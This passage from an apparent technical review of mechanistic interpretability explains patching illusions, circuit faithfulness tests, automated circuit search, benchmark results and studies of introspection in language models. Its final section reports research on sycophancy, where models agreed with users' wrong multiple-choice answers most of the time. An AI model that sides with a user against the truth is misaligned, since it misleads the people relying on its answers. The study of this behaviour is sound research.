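The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected because the output doesn't include it. The second is dormant because it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. All the information therefore travels through $h_3$.

We can now patch the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ with its value on another input, $x'$. The two inputs differ along this direction only because $h_1$ differs, but the patch spreads the difference over both units, adding $(x' - x)/2$ to each. The change to $h_1$ has no effect on the output, while the change to $h_2$ adds $2 \times (x' - x)/2$, making the output exactly $x'$. The output changes as if the network stored its input along this direction, even though $h_3$ hasn't changed. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely would not have changed the output, since $h_2$ is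 zero on both inputs.

The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 small. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that reduced the logit difference on the John and Mary task by 46.7% when patched. Patching the whole layer had a small opposite effect (−8%). A researcher can't detect this from the size of the patch, because the change along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two activations.

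If patching one direction has more effect than patching the whole activation, that is a reason to suspect an illusion but not proof of one, because different directions in the same component can cancel. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also has a larger effect than the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching what remains. An effect that persists is evidence against an illusion. In the toy network, removing $h_1$ leaves only $h_2$, and patching it changes nothing. They also compare how much the two parts vary across real examples, since a dormant part should hardly vary.

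According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. They have a point if the aim is to control the model, because the patch shows that later layers would respond to the direction. Localisation requires the stronger claim that the network uses this route on real prompts. Makelov and colleagues' extra tests seem necessary to support that claim whenever a patch covers only part of a component.

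### Interpreting combinations of results

In the table below, all effects are measured on the logit difference, and "patching" means denoising. Most rows have more than one possible explanation, and the next experiment should help separate them.

| DLA | Patching | Ablation | Likely interpretation | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Large drop | The head writes the answer, and the model depends on it | Test what it copies and what controls its attention |
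| High | High | Small drop | Later components take over or stop opposing the head | Recompute DLA after the ablation with LayerNorm frozen, then ablate the components that changed |
| High | Low | Small drop | The head favours one token on every prompt, or later layers erase its output | Swap the right answer, use unrelated text, and check whether later layers write the negative |
| High | Low | Large drop | The head contributes to the score in the same way on both prompts | Choose a pair that changes what the head reads |
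| Near zero | High | Large drop | The head supplies something that later components need | Use path patching to find which components read it |
| Near zero | High | Small drop | The head is one of several redundant routes, or the replacement values differ | Noise it with the same prompt pair, then ablate it with other high-scoring heads |
| Near zero | Low | Large drop | The head supplies information that both prompts share, or works only with another corrupted component | Change the prompt pair, patch heads together, and compare zero with mean ablation |
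| Negative | Negative | Score rises | The head suppresses the answer | Test for copy suppression, and check whether it weakens when the name movers are gone |
| Any | High for one direction, low for the whole component | Small drop | The patch uses a dormant route, or other directions cancel the effect | Remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again |

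## Tests of whether the located heads account for the behaviour

A circuit can leave out much of what the model does even when tests of each head support including that head. To check the whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the remaining circuit's output with the full model's.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when the heads in circuit $C$ work normally and mean ablation replaces all the others. $F(M)$ is the same average for the whole model $M$. Their faithfulness criterion is that the gap between the two should be small:

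$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The 26 heads of the John and Mary circuit produce a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's score.

A circuit half that size, which Wang and colleagues call the naive circuit, has a gap of only 0.1. Its 13 heads are the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two each of the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads. The gap is probably so small because the circuit's errors cancel. Leaving out the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, raises the logit difference, and leaving out some helpful heads lowers it again. Choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore favour the naive one and miss L10H7 and L11H10, which have some of the largest direct effects in the model.

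Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. It requires the circuit and the model to stay close when one removes the same heads from both, whichever heads those are. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this quantity should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A proposed circuit containing only $C_1$ is perfectly faithful. But if we remove $C_1$ from both the proposed circuit and the model, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still gives the right answer through $C_2$.

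A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built one head at a time to maximise the gap. The random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps, but the subsets built to maximise the gap gave gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained why they have this effect.

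The naive circuit, with 13 heads, does as badly as the 26-head circuit in the worst case, and it also fails the easier tests. For example, when the name movers are removed, the full model still has backup heads that copy the name, but the naive circuit has no heads left to do so. The 26-head circuit therefore does better on the easier tests, even though the naive circuit scores higher on faithfulness.

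Minimality requires every head $v$ to matter in at least one situation. For each head, there should be some set $K$ that makes this quantity large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

If the test did not use $K$, redundant heads such as the backup name movers would look useless. Every head in the circuit changes the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some choice of $K$. This requirement is easy to meet, especially since the researcher can pick a favourable $K$ for each head.

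Another common test is to remove the circuit's heads from the model and measure how far the score drops. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, took six heads with high patching scores on 50 John and Mary prompts. Their scores add up to 61.4%, but ablating all six lowers the logit difference by only 22%. Mahale attributes the gap to backup mechanisms, and self-repair probably explains part of it. However, patching scores are not shares of a total, so there was no reason to expect a drop of 61.4%. Ablating six random heads lowered the logit difference by 28.8%, more than ablating the chosen ones, so this test can't show on its own whether a circuit contains the right heads.

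### Causal scrubbing

None of these criteria checks what information passes between the heads in the circuit. If a head uses information that the explanation doesn't mention, it still has that information when the circuit runs normally.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the explanation of what the heads do as well as the list of heads. An explanation implies that certain changes to a component's input shouldn't affect the behaviour. For example, if a head only detects that a name is repeated, replacing its output with its output on another sentence with the same repetition shouldn't matter. The test makes all such replacements at once, separately on every path through the network, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

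A member of the team that found the John and Mary circuit later tested it by keeping only the circuit's heads, with their queries, keys, values and token positions as in the published diagram. All the MLP layers remained available on every path. The average logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original. A stricter version, which kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, recovered 22%.

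The standard deviation was 2.13 in both tests, larger than either average. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would rank the wrong name above the right one about a fifth of the time in the first test and a third of the time in the second. The team came to regard causal scrubbing as a more reliable check than their three criteria. By that standard, the published account explains about half of the behaviour, and less if it can't rely on unexplained computation in the MLP layers.

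### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that anyone measuring faithfulness has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- which replacement values to use
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
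- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then varied the test for the 26-head circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from single three-name sentences instead of their mean | Lower |
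| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues consider ablating connections at the specified positions the best match for the hypothesised circuit, and the median score with this method is well above 100%. A circuit that scores above 100% favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it must be missing something that makes the full model favour that name less.

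The last row of the table concerns only how the average is calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers one name to the other strongly affect the averaged percentage, and on a few of them the circuit's percentage reached tens of thousands.

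The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50%. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include whatever provides it. Mean ablation over three-name sentences supplies this information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. For example, in an early version of the original study, the team averaged over sentences in which one name always occurs twice. Ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads then had little effect because the means still contained the repetition.

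The same problem occurs even in a model whose algorithm is known exactly. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Its only active attention head reads only the token positions from the input, and these are the same for every prompt. The connection from the input to the head belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can be left out under resample ablation, which replaces that information with an identical copy.

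### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual criteria into statistical tests, some of which compare the circuit with random ones. They start with three strict tests.

The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. With $\Delta$ for the circuit's score minus the model's, the condition is

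$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac12\right| < 0.1$$

This test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are statistically related to the intact model's. If the circuit alone produces the behaviour, the two sets of scores should be unrelated. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit, measures how much the score changes when one of the new connections is removed, and repeats this thousands of times. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than removing these random additions does.

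Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits previously found in trained transformers. The Tracr circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The John and Mary circuit failed all three, as did a circuit for predicting a later year in GPT-2 small. Removing about 20% of the connections from the John and Mary circuit, and about 50% from the year circuit, hardly changed their faithfulness.

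This doesn't directly contradict the claim by Wang and colleagues that every head in their circuit is needed, because a head can matter even if several of its connections don't. They looked for a situation in which each head matters, whereas this test covers single connections with the rest of the circuit in place.

The strict tests are also easier to pass with little data. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no clear violation. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real violation, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

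The John and Mary circuit did much better when compared with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so not just any large part of the model would score as well. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size.

However, one result casts doubt on damage as a measure. When Shi and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts as replacements, ablating the John and Mary circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They suspect that the measure reflects quirks of the test data and warn against relying on it alone.

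### Automated search

Finding the John and Mary circuit took many rounds of path patching and a lot of human judgement. Automated methods instead score every connection and keep the important ones. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its embedding, heads, MLP layers and output, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

ACDC (for Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests the connections one at a time:

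1. Start at the output with every connection in place.
2. Replace what one incoming connection carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the model's output distribution changes by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection ablated. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the other connections into that component, then move back to earlier components.

ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests components. Suppose A and B both feed C, and C needs only one of them. If ACDC tests A first, it finds no effect and removes A permanently. B is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. Testing B first would have kept A instead, and either circuit would be faithful but incomplete.

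Another method, subnetwork probing, gives each part of the model an adjustable mask. It trains the masks by gradient descent to ablate as many parts as possible while keeping the output close to the original model's.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much cheaper than ACDC because it applies the gradient estimate behind attribution patching to every connection at once. For a connection from sender $u$ to receiver $v$,

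$$\hat I(u \to v) = \left(z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}$$

where $z_u$ is the sender's output, $x_v$ is the receiver's input and $f$ is the model's score. The gradient comes from the clean run. A researcher then keeps the connections with the largest estimates.

A single gradient can give a poor estimate when the model's response is curved. In the earlier example of a head that splits its attention between two positions, the gradient gave an estimate of 0.015 for a true drop of 0.498. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two runs. In that example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced attention scores between 6 and 0 gives an estimate of 0.498.

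EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) has two common versions. EAP-IG-inputs moves the input embeddings in steps from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients over those steps. EAP-IG-activations does the same with internal activations. Both need extra passes for each step, but the number of passes still doesn't grow with the number of connections.

EAP normally adds up a connection's estimates over all token positions. A position-aware version, PEAP, scores each position separately, so an effect at the second "John" can't cancel an opposite one at the last token. But positions then have to correspond across prompts, which takes extra work when the sentences differ in structure. The hand-built circuit also specifies positions.

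Models with known circuits provide a direct test of these methods. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC, subnetwork probing and an older gradient method all failed to recover the full circuits of two Tracr models. Miller and colleagues traced the failures to a mismatch between the reference circuits, which contained the connections that matter under zero ablation, and the search methods, which used resample ablation. When they redefined the reference circuits using resample ablation, all three methods recovered them perfectly. This is a useful check, but the models are tiny, and perfect recovery in them is weak evidence that the methods work in a trained language model.

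### Benchmark results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares search methods on trained models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used it. The tasks are sentences like the John and Mary ones, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark uses only pairs of model and task where the model is at least 75% accurate.

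MIB measures faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the score with every connection ablated and 1 is the full model's score:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the original and the altered prompt. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections. MIB then approximates two areas, with $C_k$ for the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections:

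$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the model. CMD (circuit-model distance) is best at 0 and increases with any difference between the circuit and the model, so it is closer to what faithfulness usually means.

This table shows some of Arad and colleagues' results. All columns show CMD except the last, which measures how well a method's scores pick out the known circuits in InterpBench, a set of purpose-built models. Higher is better in that last column. "Names" stands for the John and Mary type of task, and "counterfactual" means the replacement values come from the altered prompt.

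| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Harder science, Llama-3.1 | Known circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
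| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| Stable-edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – | – |

The bottom two rows are competition submissions. The hybrid ensemble, by Mondorf and colleagues, averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a slower pruning method. Stable-edge selection, by Nikankin and colleagues, starts from EAP-IG scores but chooses connections differently. The two methods achieved some of the best results in the competition, but only three teams took part and many entries are missing, so there is no clear overall winner.

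Integrated gradients help on the name task in Qwen-2.5, reducing CMD from 0.15 to 0.02 or less. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, plain EAP does better than either version with integrated gradients. The method that does best on the standard task therefore may not do best on others.

EAP with mean ablation looks much worse than EAP with counterfactual ablation on the name task in GPT-2, but slightly better on models with known circuits. MIB's faithfulness scores use counterfactual ablation, which probably favours methods that use it too. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for combining these methods, warns that changing the ablation can reverse a ranking and that most published code has one type of ablation built in.

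A low CMD also doesn't guarantee a good small circuit. The integral weights every percentage point of circuit size equally, so circuits with up to 3% of the connections account for only 3% of the area. A method whose circuits were useless up to that size and perfect beyond it would have a CMD of 0.03. In GPT-2 small, 3% is about 975 connections, far more than anyone could explain by hand.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which computes gradients through a modified copy of the model. On Llama-3.1, it had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. The comparison uses results from the original MIB paper, so it doesn't show whether RelP beats the later competition entries. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a method based on the geometry of answer tokens performs about as well as EAP and EAP-IG-inputs.

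### Several circuits for one behaviour

A search returns one circuit, but others may fit the same behaviour equally well. The 13-head and 26-head circuits in GPT-2 small are one example. ACDC can produce more examples because the circuit it returns depends on the order of its tests.

In the benchmark, a method's CPR can't exceed 1 plus its CMD if both scores come from the same circuits, because $f \le 1 + |1 - f|$ for any circuit. On the name task in Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.04 but a CPR of 3.20, so the two scores must come from different circuits. Circuits chosen for performance can leave out the components that oppose the right answer, which circuits chosen to match the model keep.

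The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues found that some connections have positive EAP-IG scores on one sample of prompts and negative scores on another sample from the same task. Two researchers who each ran the search once, on different samples, might therefore disagree about whether such a connection helps or hurts the model.

Arad and colleagues use bootstrapping to find unstable connections. They draw many new samples from the training prompts, score the connections on each, and discard those whose sign changes between samples. They also reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the most positive scores and fill the rest by absolute score. They then use an optimisation program to choose the connections as a set instead of picking them one by one. They suggest that removing unstable connections acts as regularisation, which makes the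 circuit behave more like the whole model.

A connection's sign may be unstable because the model uses different mechanisms for different sentences, so that the connection helps on some and hurts on others, rather than because of statistical noise. "Interpretability in the Wild", which describes the John and Mary circuit, says that each sentence template probably uses a slightly different circuit, and it has no good explanation for why the model's logit difference varies so much between sentences. Discarding unstable connections would make the average circuit more repeatable but could remove the parts that explain this variation. Repeating the bootstrap separately for each template would help distinguish differences in mechanism from noise.

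### From circuits to predictions and edits

A circuit is more convincing if it predicts behaviour that played no part in its discovery. If the John and Mary circuit is right, GPT-2 small avoids "John" because that name occurs twice, so repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses.

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
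|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| With an extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| With an extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The middle row shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the errors. The result supports the central role of repetition, but repetition isn't the whole mechanism, since the model still prefers the right name more than three quarters of the time when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues found that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a behaviour their analysis doesn't cover. They also admit that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit.

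Using a circuit to decide where to edit the model is a harder test. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) examined this for factual knowledge, and its subtitle refers to "surprising differences" between causal localisation and editing. One good reason to expect differences is that edits at other layers could also work. High patching scores at a layer show that the relevant information passes through it on the prompts tested, but an edit to an earlier layer could change that information first, and an edit to a later layer could override it. The best place to edit also depends on what else the edited weights do, which a patching experiment on one task doesn't measure.

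In the earlier work on contradictory examples, masking heads chosen by direct logit attribution worked better than masking random heads, but the benefit varied a lot between models. The safest way to judge an edit is to measure its effect directly, both on the target behaviour and on behaviours that should stay the same.

### AI agents that explain circuits

Automated search finds connections but doesn't explain what the components do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, tests an AI agent on producing these explanations. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts and a list of the components in a circuit. For each component, it proposes several hypotheses, designs prompts, runs logit-lens, attention and patching experiments, and revises the hypotheses. A final step groups components with similar roles.

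The researchers compared the agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits, using another language model to judge whether they matched. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass. Across all tasks, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component.

Agreement with a published explanation was a weak test. When asked what it knew about the John and Mary circuit, Claude recited most of it from memory, including specific heads and their roles, though it made mistakes such as listing L1H4 and L2H2 among the duplicate-token heads. During the experiments, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original terms. For another circuit, it could guess much of the published algorithm without running any experiments.

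The researchers tried to measure how much the agent relied on its results by mixing them with randomly shuffled ones:

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

If the agent were only reciting the circuit from memory, shuffling the results should not change its accuracy. Accuracy dropped substantially when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so the agent did use the results. With less noise, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent was relying on memory or because the remaining signal was still strong enough to read. This experiment can't distinguish between those explanations.

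The published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier work had called L2H6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An evaluation that scores agreement with the literature would count the agent's doubts about the label as an error.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* therefore proposes a measure that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers swap the QK and OV weights of two heads separately and measure each change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions:

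$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

They then compute a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups. For the John and Mary circuit, the published groups score 0.21 and random groups −0.28. The agent's groups average 0.03, and those from the single-pass system average −0.08. Across repeated runs, groupings with higher scores tend to agree better with the published grouping, with a rank correlation of 0.739. For the same task in Pythia-160M, the correlation is 0.034.

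The measure tests whether heads belong in the same group, but not whether the description of their role is correct. It may also separate heads that perform the same function in different layers, because weights suited to the residual stream at one layer may not work at another.

Circuits that are not in the literature would test the descriptions more directly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds an explanation benchmark on InterpBench, where the circuits are known by construction. An agent is less likely to have memorised these than the John and Mary circuit, at least until the answers appear in its training data. But an agent that explains purpose-built circuits well might still struggle with those in trained language models, where heads often have several roles and no complete answer is known.

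## Use on larger models and other behaviours

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the John and Mary task has one right and one wrong name. Researchers have since tried the same methods on models hundreds of times larger and on behaviours that are harder to reduce to a choice between two words, though they rarely use every stage.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of circuit analysis on a large model. It examined how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it produces the letter of the correct answer once it has identified the correct answer text.

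Direct logit attribution (DLA), attention patterns and activation patching worked much as they do in small models. Together they identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that produce the answer. Some of the heads promote the correct letter, and Lieberum and colleagues tried to work out what information these heads use. On ordinary questions, they could compress the heads' queries, keys and values into far fewer dimensions without loss. The queries and keys seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "second item".

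The methods for finding heads scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters, but the explanation of what those heads do was still incomplete. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, B always labels the second answer, so a head that tracks position behaves the same as one that tracks the letter. When Lieberum and colleagues randomised the labels, their explanation covered only part of the heads' behaviour.

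### Keeping track of what is in a box

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used path patching to trace attention heads, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, describe changes to them, and end with an unfinished sentence about one box. For example, if the peach starts in Box 1, a later sentence puts the watch there too, and the prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", then either "peach" or "watch" is a correct answer.

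Starting from the output, they found four groups of heads:

- Group A, in later layers, attends from the last token to the right object and raises its logit.
- Group B, in middle layers, attends from the last token to the box number in the question. It sends Group A the object's place in the order of the text.
- Group C acts at the box number in the question, attends to the previous mention of that number, and supplies Group B with this position.
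- Group D acts at that previous mention, in early layers. It attends to the phrase describing the box and ties the object to the number.

This resembles the John and Mary circuit, where middle heads also send a position signal that steers late heads towards a word to copy. Earlier work had found the four groups for boxes whose contents never change. Tang and colleagues traced the peach and the watch separately to test whether the model handles a newly added object in the same way.

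The two circuits share a fair number of heads in Groups A and B but hardly any in C and D. However, when Tang and colleagues patched one group at a time from one circuit to the other, Group D gave the highest accuracy of the four. Its heads therefore seem to do the same job in both circuits even though they are mostly different heads, so the small overlap is not evidence that the model binds the two objects by different methods.

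Removing an object was much harder to trace. Activation patching needs a second prompt that differs in one detail, and many such changes produce nonsense, such as a prompt that removes an object that isn't there. Tang and colleagues instead compared prompts with and without the removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but the removed object's logit rose less. A researcher looking for heads with a negative DLA might find none, because the object can fall in rank without anything lowering its logit.

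Tang and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the residual stream. The probes could detect a removal both at the object's name and at the box number. To test which signal the model uses, they erased the directions that the probes rely on. Erasing them at the object's name, in early layers, made the model predict the removed object again, but erasing them at the box number did not. The model therefore seems to mark the object as removed from everywhere instead of from one box.

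The original dataset couldn't reveal this, because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations where a global mark should cause errors. For the prompts with errors, they also tried erasing the mark and reported the best result from any single layer.

| Situation | Object wrongly left out: CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out: Llama-3.1-70B | Errors fixed: CodeLlama-13B | Errors fixed: Llama-3.1-70B |
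|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

Predicting new failures is better evidence for a mechanism than recovering a score on the original prompts. The larger model almost never fails in the third situation, so a global mark can't be its whole mechanism. The 50% in that row comes from only a handful of prompts.

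Tang and colleagues could not find the heads that use the mark. A better pair of prompts might help. If Box 2 holds a clock and a jar, one prompt could describe removing the clock and the other removing the jar. Both removals are possible, and the two prompts have opposite correct answers, so the logit difference would be well defined.

### Reporting a change to the model's own activations

Activation patching usually compares two different texts. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text the same and changes the model's internal state. The prompt lists ten labelled words. In some runs, the researchers add a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of these words in an early layer. The model has to name the affected position or answer "none".

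Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3-4B named the right position 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These figures come from concepts that Zou and colleagues selected because the models located them well. With random vectors of the same size, the models were right at most 7% of the time, so they were not responding to just any disturbance.

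To find the heads, they ran the model with an added vector and replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the run without the vector. They call the run without the vector "clean", but in this report's terms the clean run is the one with the vector, because it shows the behaviour, so this is noising. Most heads had almost no effect on accuracy. The exceptions, which they call router heads, were L24H29 and L24H31 in Qwen, L17H24 in Llama, and L29H1 and L29H11 in Gemma.

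Router heads attend to the token just after the altered word. To test whether this attention determines the answer, Zou and colleagues added the vector at one word but forced the router heads to put all their attention on the token after a different word. The table shows the models' answers, averaged over the six sets of labels.

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
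| The position that the heads now attend to | 63% | 70% | 36% |
| The position with the added vector | 2% | 4% | 28% |
| Some other position | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| None | 33% | 18% | 31% |

In Qwen and Llama, the answers follow the heads' attention. In Gemma, the result depends on the labels. With digits in their usual order, the position with the added vector was still the more common answer, by 47% to 36%, and it was also more common with number words in order. Other heads in Gemma probably also carry the location.

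In this test, the word at the new position was unaltered, but the router heads' attention to that position was enough to make the model name it. The heads' values must therefore identify a position whether or not its word has been altered, and the added vector matters because it changes where the heads attend. The result also held when Zou and colleagues shuffled the labels, so the heads don't depend on a fixed link between the third word and the label "2". The mechanism that moves the evidence from the altered word to the token after it is still unknown.

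Replacing one head at a time did not explain why a model reports a change at all, so Zou and colleagues trained a mask to choose 32 heads together from the layers before the routers. Restoring these "gate heads" to their values from the unaltered run raised the rate of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. The trained choice clearly differed in effect from a random choice in all three models only once the group reached somewhere between 16 and 32 heads, which suggests that the signal is spread over many heads.

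A final test inserted two sets of outputs into an unaltered run: gate outputs from a run with the vector at one position, and router outputs from a run with the vector at another. The models named the routers' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gates' position in 3% to 5%. The two groups have largely different roles, though both affect how often a model reports a change. The Llama results need some caution because that model names a position in 37% of unaltered runs.

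### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong answer. Seven models agreed with the user 64% of the time on average. The internal analysis covers two of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

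They applied the logit lens at each layer and rescaled the logit $l_x$ of each answer so that the lowest of the four, $l_{\text{low}}$, scores 0 and the highest, $l_{\text{high}}$, scores 1:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}$$

In Llama, the user's answer overtakes the correct one at about layer 19. The score can help show when the order changes, but not how much the model favours either answer, since logits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 give the same four scores as logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

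*When Truth Is Overridden* then patches a whole layer, number 32 of Llama's 32, between runs with and without the user's opinion. Patching from the run without the opinion reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. Replacing the last token's residual stream after the final layer always gives the other run's answer, so this patch may have done little more than swap the outputs, and it doesn't show that late layers cause sycophancy. Patching layers 16 to 19, where the preferences diverge, would be more informative.

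The study doesn't analyse individual heads, and its prompts would make that difficult because the added sentence changes their length. A matched pair of prompts could both include the sentence and differ only in the letter that the user favours. Patching might then mostly find heads that copy any letter mentioned in the prompt. Simple copying can't fully explain the behaviour, though, because models agreed less when the same opinion began with "They believe" instead of "I believe".

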